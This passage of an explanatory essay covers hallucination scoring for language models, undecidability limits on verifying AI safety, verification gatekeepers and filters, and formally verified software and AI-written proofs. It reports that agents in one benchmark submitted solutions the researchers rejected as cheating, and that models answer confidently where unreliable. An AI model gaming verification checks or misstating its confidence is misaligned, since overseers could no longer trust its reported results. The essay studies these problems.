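which is above zero only when c is more than 75%. At 60% confidence, answering loses 0.6 points on average. At 90% it gains 0.6. More generally, with a penalty of L points, answering pays only above a confidence of L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%.

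Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty for a wrong answer. No single penalty suits every use, because an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. If the instructions give the penalty, a model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back where errors do more harm, and examiners can check whether it adjusts. They also want these instructions added to the tests that developers already compete on, since a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

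A model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated by a common measure, but its answers will still mislead people who ignore the confidence figure.

### Four models and 4,326 questions

In February 2026 the researchers gave the SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A typical question is in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The researchers first asked each question without mentioning scoring. They then tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and says "I don't know" if they disagree.

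The table gives the results for prompts that did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions, and the scores in the last column, are calculated from rounded scores that Kalai and colleagues report, so they may be off by about one in the last digit.

| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | One answer | 71% | 28% | 1% | −0.1 |
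| Gemini 3 Pro | Two answers compared | 61% | 9% | 30% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | One answer | 49% | 44% | 7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | Two answers compared | 42% | 14% | 44% | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | One answer | 49% | 47% | 4% | −0.9 |
| Grok 4 | Two answers compared | 36% | 15% | 49% | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One answer | 37% | 30% | 33% | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two answers compared | 34% | 20% | 46% | −0.3 |

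Comparing answers removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

The researchers then repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question, which helped a little. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models still scored below zero when they did not compare answers. A program that said "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher, at zero. The models had in effect been told to answer only if they were more than 75% or 90% sure, but they answered many questions on which they were much less reliable than that.

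Under the stated rules, comparing two answers improved every model's score at every penalty. That includes a penalty of zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. This is the main evidence for the proposal, because it gives developers who compete on such a test a reason to adopt the method.

The experiment is a poor guide to which model is best. The researchers used default settings and did not equalise the cost of running the models, and three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI. The error rates apply only to SimpleQA's questions, which may be much harder than the ones people usually ask.

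A newer model was no better at declining to answer on a different test. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the company Artificial Analysis. This was the highest accuracy on that test up to then, but the model's hallucination rate was nearly nine in ten. The test calculates that rate only over the questions a model fails to answer correctly, here 43% of the total, so GPT-5.5 was wrong on somewhat under 39% of all the questions and declined to answer only a few per cent. The website calls such results "structurally inevitable" and cites the *Nature* paper, although the paper argues that better scoring could change them.

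### The price of abstaining

Some of the answers a model withholds would have been right. For every 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro avoided 19 errors and lost 10 correct answers by comparing its answers, while GPT-5 avoided 30 errors and lost 7 correct answers. The tradeoff is worthwhile for all four models if an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good.

Abstaining also works only as well as the model can detect its own likely errors. Even after the comparison, a quarter of the answers that GPT-5 still gave were wrong, as were more than a third of Claude Opus 4.5's. The comparison misses an error when a model gives the same wrong answer twice. Kalai and colleagues note that looking things up also reduces hallucinations, but a model whose search finds nothing must still either guess or abstain.

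Producing new text involves a further trade-off. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), studied a program that sees valid examples from an unknown collection and has to produce new ones. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas extended this work in 2025. As Kalai and colleagues summarise the two papers, for many kinds of collection, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

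A small example shows the conflict. Suppose the valid outputs are either all the whole numbers or all but one, and the program sees more and more valid numbers but never learns which case it is in. It can eventually stop making errors by always producing a number larger than any it has seen. Once it has seen a number larger than the missing one, if there is one, everything it produces will be valid. But it will never produce the smaller numbers it hasn't seen.

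Now suppose the program tries to settle on exactly the valid numbers. An opponent can start showing it every number except 7. Sooner or later the program must rule out 7, because 7 may be the exception. The opponent then shows it 7 and holds back another unseen number until the program rules that out too. If this goes on forever, every number eventually appears, so all of them are valid, and the program has wrongly ruled out a valid number again and again.

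The example depends on the program receiving only valid numbers. If it also received a list of invalid ones, it could treat every number as valid until an exception appeared, and it would make no mistakes after that. Pretraining data is mostly human-written text, without a comparable set of labelled falsehoods, but post-training can mark a model's wrong answers as wrong.

The trade-off matters less for factual questions than for other uses of a language model. Someone who asks for a birthday needs only one correct date, so the model does not have to be able to produce every true sentence about that birthday. A novelist who wants fresh ideas, or a chemist who wants a list of every compound that might work, loses more when a model keeps to safe answers.

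## A program that checks every other program

The calculator-and-database system that Kalai and colleagues describe never hallucinates, and it is simple enough that anyone can see why. For a larger program, the ideal assurance would be a second program that reads the first one's code and reports whether it will always behave as required. No such checker can be right about every program, even if the only requirement is that the program eventually finishes.

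### The halting problem

A program that counts from 1 to 100 will finish, and one that repeats a step with no stopping rule will run forever. It is harder to tell what will happen with a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. Running the program can reveal that it stops, but if it is still going after a year, it may stop the next day or never.

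The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program finishes on that input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof that no program can do this. Suppose one could, and call it H. A programmer could then use H to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program p and does the following:

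1. Use H to find out whether p finishes when its input is its own text.
2. If H answers yes, loop forever.
3. If H answers no, stop.

Contrary can be run on its own text. If H answers that Contrary finishes on this input, Contrary loops forever, and if H answers that it doesn't, Contrary stops. H is wrong either way, so no correct H exists. This is a diagonal argument because Contrary reverses H's answer about each program's behaviour on its own text.

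Textbooks usually credit the proof to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that neither the proof nor the word "halt" appears there. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no program can tell whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, a problem that is easy to convert into the halting problem and back. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

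### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs compute. Call a property *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it, and *semantic* if it depends only on a program's outputs for each input, including whether there is any output at all. Rice's theorem states that

no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property.

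For example, suppose a checker could decide whether any program ever outputs a certain password. For any program M and input i, we can write a new program that runs M on i without displaying anything, then outputs the password. The new program outputs the password if and only if M finishes on i. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. The general proof replaces the step that outputs the password with one that runs a program that has the property. It assumes that a program with no output lacks the property. If that is false, the same argument works for the opposite property.

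The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. A computer can easily count the lines of a program or check whether it contains the word "while".

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem to AI safety in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that people have agreed on a *judge*, a program that takes an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. A model counts as safe if the judge would accept its output for every input. Some programs meet this condition and others don't, so by Rice's theorem no checker can decide it for all programs. A universal safety checker is therefore impossible even if people agree on what counts as harmful.

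Both theorems are worst-case claims about an unlimited collection of programs. They don't imply that any particular AI system is impossible to check, or establish how often a good checker would fail on the programs people actually write.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

H had to answer yes or no every time. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan allow the checker to abstain. They call an AI system *accurate* if it either answers correctly or abstains on every problem. A group of people *trusts* the system if all of them assume it is accurate. The system is *human-level* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level all at once.

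The simplest version of the proof concerns a checker A that always finishes and makes no random choices. It uses a program G, which can reproduce its own text by a standard programming trick:

1. Run A to find out whether G finishes.
2. If A answers that it does, loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A answers that G finishes, G loops forever and A is wrong. If A answers that G does not finish, G finishes and A is wrong. An accurate A must therefore abstain, and then G finishes. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this argument and conclude that G finishes, but A can't give that answer without making it false.

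Trust gives people the premise that A is accurate, which lets them prove something they otherwise couldn't. This raises the standard a human-level system has to meet, even though the checker itself stays the same.

The full proof also covers a checker A that makes random choices or sometimes never finishes. It uses a new program that takes two inputs, another program P and a *trace*, which is a step-by-step record of A examining P. If the trace is genuine and ends with A approving P, the new program runs P on the same two inputs and returns P's output with the word "Not" in front. Otherwise it stops at once. If A is accurate, every P it approves finishes, so the new program always finishes too. But if A could approve the new program, there would be a trace of that approval. Given its own text and that trace, the new program would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is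 impossible.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other semantic properties, including harmlessness. A program can run the checker on itself, then do harm if the checker labels it harmless and nothing harmful otherwise. An accurate checker can never label this program harmless, because the program would then do harm. Since it never gets that label, the program is harmless. This version assumes that the checker always finishes and does no harm while running.

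### Calibrated systems

Allowing occasional errors does not avoid the problem, at least under the paper's definition of calibration. Suppose a system that makes random choices checks a program that may also make them, and outputs "finishes" with probability p. Panigrahy and Sharan call the system calibrated if, for every program, the true chance of finishing is within 25 percentage points of p whenever p is above zero, and a matching condition holds for "does not finish".

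The program that defeats such a system runs it on the program's own text again and again, to find out with 99% confidence whether p is above or below one half. If p seems to be above, the program loops forever. If it seems to be below, the program stops. The possible cases are:

| Chance that the system outputs "finishes" | Chance that the program finishes | Within 25 points? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | At most 1% | No |
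| Exactly 50% | At most 10% | No |
| Between 0% and 50% | At least 99% | No |
| 0% | At least 99% | The condition doesn't apply |

A calibrated system can therefore never output "finishes" for this program, although the program nearly always finishes. The paper concludes that the system must always abstain, but its definition also allows an occasional "does not finish".

A weather forecaster's calibration depends on many forecasts, so one bad forecast among thousands barely affects it. The theorem does not rule out a program checker that is calibrated in this sense, because the checker could be wrong about one purpose-built program and still have an excellent overall record.

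### Why outsiders can answer

Humans have an advantage in the proof because they are not the checker. Suppose Alice never says anything false, and someone asks her, "Will you answer no to this question?" Either answer would be false, so she has to stay silent. A friend who trusts her can correctly predict that she won't answer no, but this doesn't make the friend a better reasoner. Similarly, a second program with very little ability could answer correctly about G, since G consults only A.

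The definition of human-level is also very demanding. A system that could reproduce every proof in every mathematics library but had to abstain on G would not qualify. Probably no individual person would qualify either, because other people have found proofs that he or she could not. Panigrahy and Sharan defend the definition by arguing that a chess engine that struggled with positions most players find easy would be missing some part of human thinking. But those positions would be hard for the engine because of a weakness in its play, whereas G is hard for A because G runs A and does the opposite.

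Panigrahy and Sharan also suggest, somewhat speculatively, that programs that consult the system judging them may not be far-fetched once AI systems are general-purpose. Such programs could well exist, but a safety checker could withhold approval from them. In the harmlessness example, it would withhold approval from a harmless program written to do harm if approved.

The theorem resembles an older argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and by Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. Lucas and Penrose held that humans can see that the statement is true, so human minds can do something no machine can. Critics answer that seeing this requires knowing the system is consistent, and that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

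Panigrahy and Sharan treat the disputed premise as an assumption, which they call trust, and draw a narrower conclusion. Under their theorem, a machine could still match humans if it sometimes errs, or if nobody assumes that it never does. The human proof depends on trusting the machine, and they accept that this trust can be mistaken. Someone who trusted an inaccurate A could "prove" that G finishes when it runs forever.

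### Cases too complex to certify

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a limit that does not depend on self-reference. Here the verifier is a fixed formal system that never proves anything false. It examines single records, each containing an AI system's input, its output and the policy the output must follow. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a record x, written K(x), is the measure Legg used for sequences, the length of the shortest program that prints it. The theorem is that, for every large enough n, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form

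x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n.

The proof follows Legg's argument about predictors. If the verifier could prove such a statement, a program far shorter than n bits could search for the proof and print the record described in the statement, so the statement would be false.

Hasan concludes that a fixed verifier cannot certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity, but the theorem only rules out proving that a case both complies and is highly complex. Suppose the policy is that a car must not exceed 50 km/h, and a record contains a million random sensor readings and a speed of 40. The record is extremely complex, but anyone can prove that it complies by comparing 40 with 50. The paper's own remedy, attaching a proof of compliance to each record, also requires such proofs to exist.

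A similar limit does hold for properties covered by Rice's theorem, such as never outputting the password. Suppose a sound verifier could certify all but finitely many of the programs that never output it. Someone could list the exceptions. Given any program, a computer could then check the list and search for a proof, while also running the program on more and more inputs to see whether the password appeared. One of these searches would eventually succeed, so the computer could decide whether any program ever outputs the password, which Rice's theorem rules out. The verifier must therefore miss infinitely many good programs. Only finitely many programs have a complexity below any given number, so some of those it misses must be at least that complex, however large the number.

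### Checkers that reject good programs

A checker can reject some good programs and still never approve a bad one. For example, a program with no loops and no way to call itself must finish, because each line runs at most once. A checker that approves only such programs never approves one that runs forever, but it rejects much useful software. More sophisticated checkers approve more programs and still no bad ones, but none can approve every good one.

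Tools that check whether programs finish typically answer "unknown" when they can't find a proof. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with such tools on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 software verification competition. The task was to decide whether each program finishes on all inputs. A correct "finishes" earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 32, and "unknown" scored zero. Answering "finishes" therefore scores better on average than "unknown" only when the chance of being right is above 32/34, or about 94%. A correct "runs forever" earned 1 point if the model also described an infinite run that a separate program could verify, and a wrong one lost 16.

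The researchers collected 20 answers per program from each model, drew ten of them at random, and recorded "unknown" unless the yes-or-no verdicts among those ten all agreed. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third in the competition, behind the specialised tool PROTON. The models did not have the same computing limits as the tools, so the ranking is only a rough comparison. Abstaining made a large difference for weaker models. GPT-4o scored −5,145 with single answers and 546 with the unanimity rule. Answering "unknown" every time would have scored zero.

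These scores measure average performance and don't guarantee that any particular verdict is correct. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program runs forever, its description of the infinite run passed verification only 41% of the time. A system that released only answers with verified descriptions would be much safer if the verifying program was correct, but it would discard more than half of these correct answers.

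### Building only from parts that halt

Engineers can write programs in a form that is easier to check than arbitrary programs. Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems only from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always finishes. If its input always has L bits, a computer could in principle try all 2^L inputs and have the judge examine each output. Safety is then decidable, but trying every input is hardly practical. A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are about 10²³⁶ possible images.

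Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed halting also makes other properties decidable, but this fails if inputs can be of any length instead of a fixed one. For example, a program could take a number n, run some other program M for n steps, and output the password if M has finished by then. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs the password requires deciding whether M ever finishes, which is the halting problem.

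Their more practical suggestion is a filter. The judge examines each output the model produces, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless substitute. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the judge only has to assess one output at a time instead of predicting the outputs for all possible inputs. The guarantee depends on the quality of the judge, and they acknowledge that defining one is the main practical difficulty. The substitutes also make the system less useful, as with any form of abstention.

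Loops can undo the guarantee. A language model stops after a fixed number of words, but an AI agent calls the model repeatedly until it has finished a task, which may never happen. The judge might then never receive a final output to assess. One remedy is a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a goal with a growing time penalty,

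value = reward − cost of time used,

so that continuing eventually costs more than any reward is worth. The counter is the stronger safeguard. The penalty makes stopping the better choice, but the system must still recognise this and act on it, whereas the counter stops it regardless.

The paper, by its own description, restates established theorems, and it claims less than its title suggests. A system that halts can still be unsafe, and halting only makes its safety easier to check.

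### Finite machines

No real computer has the unlimited memory that the halting proof assumes. A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states. If it receives no outside input and makes no random choices, each state determines the next. If it is still running after 2^M steps, it must have repeated a state and will repeat the same cycle forever. A checker could therefore run any program on that computer for 2^M steps to find out whether it ever finishes.

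With 80 bits of memory, this would take about two weeks at a billion billion steps a second. With a million bits, far less than a phone has, the number of steps has more than 300,000 digits. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a related limit for programs with a deadline of T steps. For any accurate system, there is a program on which the system must abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. Yet people who trust the system can prove in a few lines that this program will miss the deadline. With more than T steps, the system could run the program to check whether it finishes in time.

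Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the finiteness of AI systems does not make Melo and colleagues' proposal workable. Checking one finite system is decidable, but every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 shows that checking whether a property holds on all finite systems, however large, is undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI that rewrites its own code needs this wider guarantee because nobody knows what it will become.

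However, a program that rewrites itself only changes what is in the computer's memory. On fixed hardware, it stays within the same 2^M states, so the wider guarantee matters only if the system can move to other machines or expand its own.

Gumbau Mezquita also uses Rice's theorem to prove that no program can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether the system will still be safe after its next modification. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. But designers could add a fixed gatekeeper that accepts a modification only with a proof that the new version is safe. If the system starts out safe and cannot bypass the gatekeeper, every later version will be safe too, even if its behaviour keeps changing. The paper discusses requiring such proofs and treats it as a sacrifice of generality. The system would indeed have to forgo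 some safe improvements that nobody had proved safe.

The time that checking takes is still a problem. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, classes safety verification as coNP-complete, even when some error is allowed. For problems in this class, one harmful input is enough to refute a claim of safety, but every known way of confirming that there are none can take exponentially long. Yao presents this as one of five proofs that machine learning can never produce safe, highly capable AI. That conclusion is much too strong, because the result describes the hardest cases among all the systems a flexible design could produce, and engineers can choose to build systems that are easier to check.

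## Software and neural networks with proofs of correctness

Programmers who want a proof of correctness usually write the program so that a proof is possible, which avoids the hard cases behind Rice's theorem. They first need a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program has to do. They then use formal verification to produce a machine-checked proof that the program meets the specification for every input, including inputs no tester would think to try.

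Suppose a shopping website has to display the total price of a customer's basket. To save time, the program doesn't add up the whole basket whenever it changes. It stores one number, t, adds an item's price when the customer puts the item in, and subtracts the price when the customer takes it out. The proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout:

t = sum of the prices in the basket.

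An empty basket has t = 0, so the invariant holds at the start. Adding an item that costs p raises both sides by p, and removing it lowers both sides by p, provided the item was in the basket. These three steps prove that the invariant holds after any sequence of additions and removals, of which there are infinitely many. If the program let a customer remove an item that wasn't in the basket, the removal step would fail and reveal the missing check.

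The proof also assumes that t can be any whole number. If the computer stores t in 16 bits, a total of 65,536 pence becomes 0. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the website displays the wrong price.

### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the computer. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first proof of correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel. They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks each step but needs people to guide it.

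The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification states what each operation does but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team generated it automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The last level is the C code that runs on the computer.

| Part | Lines | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | 4 months |
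| Haskell prototype | 5,700 | 2 years |
| Executable specification | 13,000 | 3 months |
| C code | 8,700 | 2 months |
| Proof, with its libraries | 200,000 | 20 years |

Nine of the 20 person-years of work on the proof went into tools and libraries that other projects could use, and Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar kernel to take about six.

The proof shows that the abstract specification allows everything the C code does. As in the basket example, the team defined when a state of the C program matches a state in the specification, then proved that every operation that starts from matching states ends in matching states. User programs can do anything in this model, so the proof also covers malicious ones. The proof required more than 150 invariants, and proving them took most of the effort.

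If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, and every request to it finishes. The halting problem did not prevent the team from proving this, because they had to prove it for only one program, which they had designed to be verified.

Student projects and a port to another type of processor had already uncovered 16 defects in the C code. Verification uncovered another 144. The earlier stage of the proof, which compared the two specifications, had led to about 500 changes, roughly half of them because of bugs. Many of those bugs were missing checks on user input.

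Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, which translates C into processor instructions, was correct. They assumed the same of the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code, and the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that also cover the translated instructions, so the proofs for some versions of the kernel no longer assume that the compiler is correct.

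According to the seL4 project's website, nobody has found a failure to meet the specification in the kernel's verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about the compiler and hardware. This is the project's own record, but a lack of testing doesn't easily explain the difference, because the same tests and users exercised both kinds of code.

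A proof like this cannot show that the specification describes what people want. Klein and colleagues answer that a person is more likely to spot a mistake in the abstract specification than in the C code, because the specification uses simpler concepts and is a third of the size when both are in the same notation.

### Errors that survive a proof

Outside researchers have also looked for errors in verified software. In 2011, a group tested eleven C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had translated the program incorrectly. They reported 325 bugs and found wrong translations in every commercial compiler within a few hours.

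One of the eleven was CompCert, which has a proof that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six wrong translations, all caused by front-end code that the proof did not cover. Two other bugs arose because the formal description of the processor omitted the limit on a 16-bit number, much as the basket proof did. CompCert's developers then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, after six years of processor time, the new version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith had found no wrong translations.

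*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. Such systems are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or never, and any computer may fail. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code, writing tests, and checking for bugs known from similar unverified systems.

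Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk. In one system, this code could only handle client requests that arrived in one piece, and it crashed when it received half of one. In another, the network could deliver an old message a second time, and the server would then apply the old update again over newer data. The proofs for both verified parts assumed a more reliable network than the real one.

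Two more bugs were in specifications. One specification allowed the server to carry out the same request twice, so a program that did so would still pass verification. The other three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make a tool report success for an incorrect program.

| Where the error lay | CompCert, excluding crashes | Three distributed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 0 | 0 |
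| Unverified code around it | 6 | 11 |
| Specification or description of the hardware | 2 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 3 |

The first row is the best evidence that proofs work in practice. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months, looking specifically for mistakes in the verified rules for exchanging messages, and found none. Mature unverified systems have many such mistakes. The 16 bugs they found were in components of only a few hundred lines, which are small enough to test thoroughly, and their testing tool detects 13 of them.

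### AI that writes the proofs

Proving the seL4 kernel correct took about nine times as much labour as developing it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to the labour of proof than to any limit of theory. Language models are well suited to writing proofs even though they make mistakes, because a proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step.

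*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) contains 12,504 specifications. For each one, a model has to write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Models succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus fill in many proof steps automatically, which may partly explain their higher rates, but the problems also differed between languages. On an easier task, adding missing hints to existing Dafny programs so that Dafny can verify them, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

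Proving single statements has since become almost routine. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) used 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, a collection of statements from real verification projects in Lean. In October 2026, general-purpose coding agents solved between 93 and 100 of them without special tools. The surrounding software still mattered, as the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all 100 in one set-up and 70 in another, which cost $33.17 to run.

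Whole software projects are harder to write and prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 projects translated into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. Each agent had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications and completed 27 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out.

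The best agent failed on 12.7% of the specifications, and its failures were concentrated in certain projects. If they had been random, it would almost never have completed an average-sized project, which had 63 specifications. Nine of the unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left. These usually depended on a few invariants that the agent never found, so more attempts at the individual proofs would not have helped.

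The largest Lean proof so far is of a mathematical result, Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Claude turned a simplified version of that proof into a form that Lean could check, as Anthropic announced the following month. They took 11 days and produced 13 million lines and about six billion tokens (words or parts of words) of output. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem.

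Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to do the same job. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what this kind of checking can now do.

A reader can trust the result without reading the 13 million lines, provided they trust the checker and the basic axioms and confirm that the one-line statement really is Fermat's Last Theorem. A separate program found that the statement matches the version in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. Software specifications are rarely that short. The one for seL4 has 4,900 lines, and somebody has to judge whether they describe the right kernel. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) similarly argues that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier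 to trust.

### Bugs in the checker and gaps in the specification

Proof checkers can contain bugs too. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean appeared to accept. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean had two ways of extracting a piece of text. If the requested position was far beyond the end of the text, the mathematical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Using both, one could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows.

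The bug was outside Lean's *kernel*, the small central program that checks proof steps. The false proof worked only because it used an optional Lean feature that trusts the results of compiled code. That feature appears as an extra axiom when a user lists a proof's assumptions. Claude's proof of the theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent checkers also examined it, so this trick could not have produced it.

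Another test involved lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems is

decompress(compress(data)) = data

for any data smaller than a gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent then attacked the program with 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find that a tiny file claiming to contain an enormous amount of data could crash the program, because nobody had verified the part that reads a file's stated size.

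The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs in order to run. The proof assumed that this code was correct. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. With n at its maximum of 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the runtime then tried to fit all n bytes into that space. This is the same mistake as in the basket.

The compression theorem is also weaker than it looks. A program that returned its data unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. Other requirements can rule out such a program, but somebody has to think of them. Ye and colleagues give the example of a bank whose software must set the balance of a new account to zero. Software that also set everyone else's balance to zero would still meet that requirement.

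Some faulty specifications can be detected because no program can meet them. For example, no program can meet both a specification that requires a new account to be empty and one that requires it to contain a £10 welcome bonus. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet, that a group of specifications contradicted one another, or that the supplied code was wrong. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The method cannot detect a specification that is possible to meet but requires the wrong behaviour.

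Agents also exploited the fact that the specifications didn't require the code to be fast. In five cases, they replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to verify. They then proved all 250 specifications involved, up from 201 with the original code. The researchers accepted these solutions as correct but rejected others as cheating, which accounted for 14% of the specifications that the best agent failed to prove.

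AI now writes specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that studies existing software, decides what to specify and proves it, with almost no human labour. The system produced more than 1,200 theorems about three pieces of software and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of its value than the number of theorems, because the theorems could all be true and still omit an important property.

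### What can be proved about a neural network

Nobody can write a specification for recognising a cat. If someone could define exactly which arrangements of pixels show one, there would be little need for a program that learns from examples. Researchers therefore prove narrower statements about neural networks. A common one is that no small change to a given image alters the network's answer:

if every pixel of x is within ε of the same pixel of a, then label(x) = label(a).

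Here a is the original image, x is any altered version and ε is the largest change allowed to a pixel. If each pixel in a 784-pixel black-and-white image can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ versions, or about 10³⁷⁴. A proof covers all of them, so they don't have to be tested one by one.

The statement covers only the neighbourhood of one image, and it can be true even if the label is wrong. A network that labelled every image a cat would satisfy it for every a and every ε.

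Most of these proofs work by tracking how large or small each number inside the network can become. Many networks are built from units that output max(0, z), which means that they pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. Consider a tiny network with two such units and one input, x, between −1 and 1:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, so a verifier that stopped there would have to return "unknown". The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is positive or zero, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, which completes the proof.

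Splitting every unit this way always settles the question, but n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Good tools avoid most of the splits, but no known method avoids an exponential number in the worst case, because finding an input that breaks the requirement is *NP-complete*. A computer can check a proposed answer to such a problem quickly, but a fast method for finding answers would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems, and decades of work have produced none.

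One of those problems is a kind of logic puzzle, which we can build into a network. The puzzle asks for values of a, b, c and so on, each 0 for false or 1 for true, that make every clause in a list true. A typical clause is "a or b or not c". A few units can calculate

min(1, a + b + (1 − c)),

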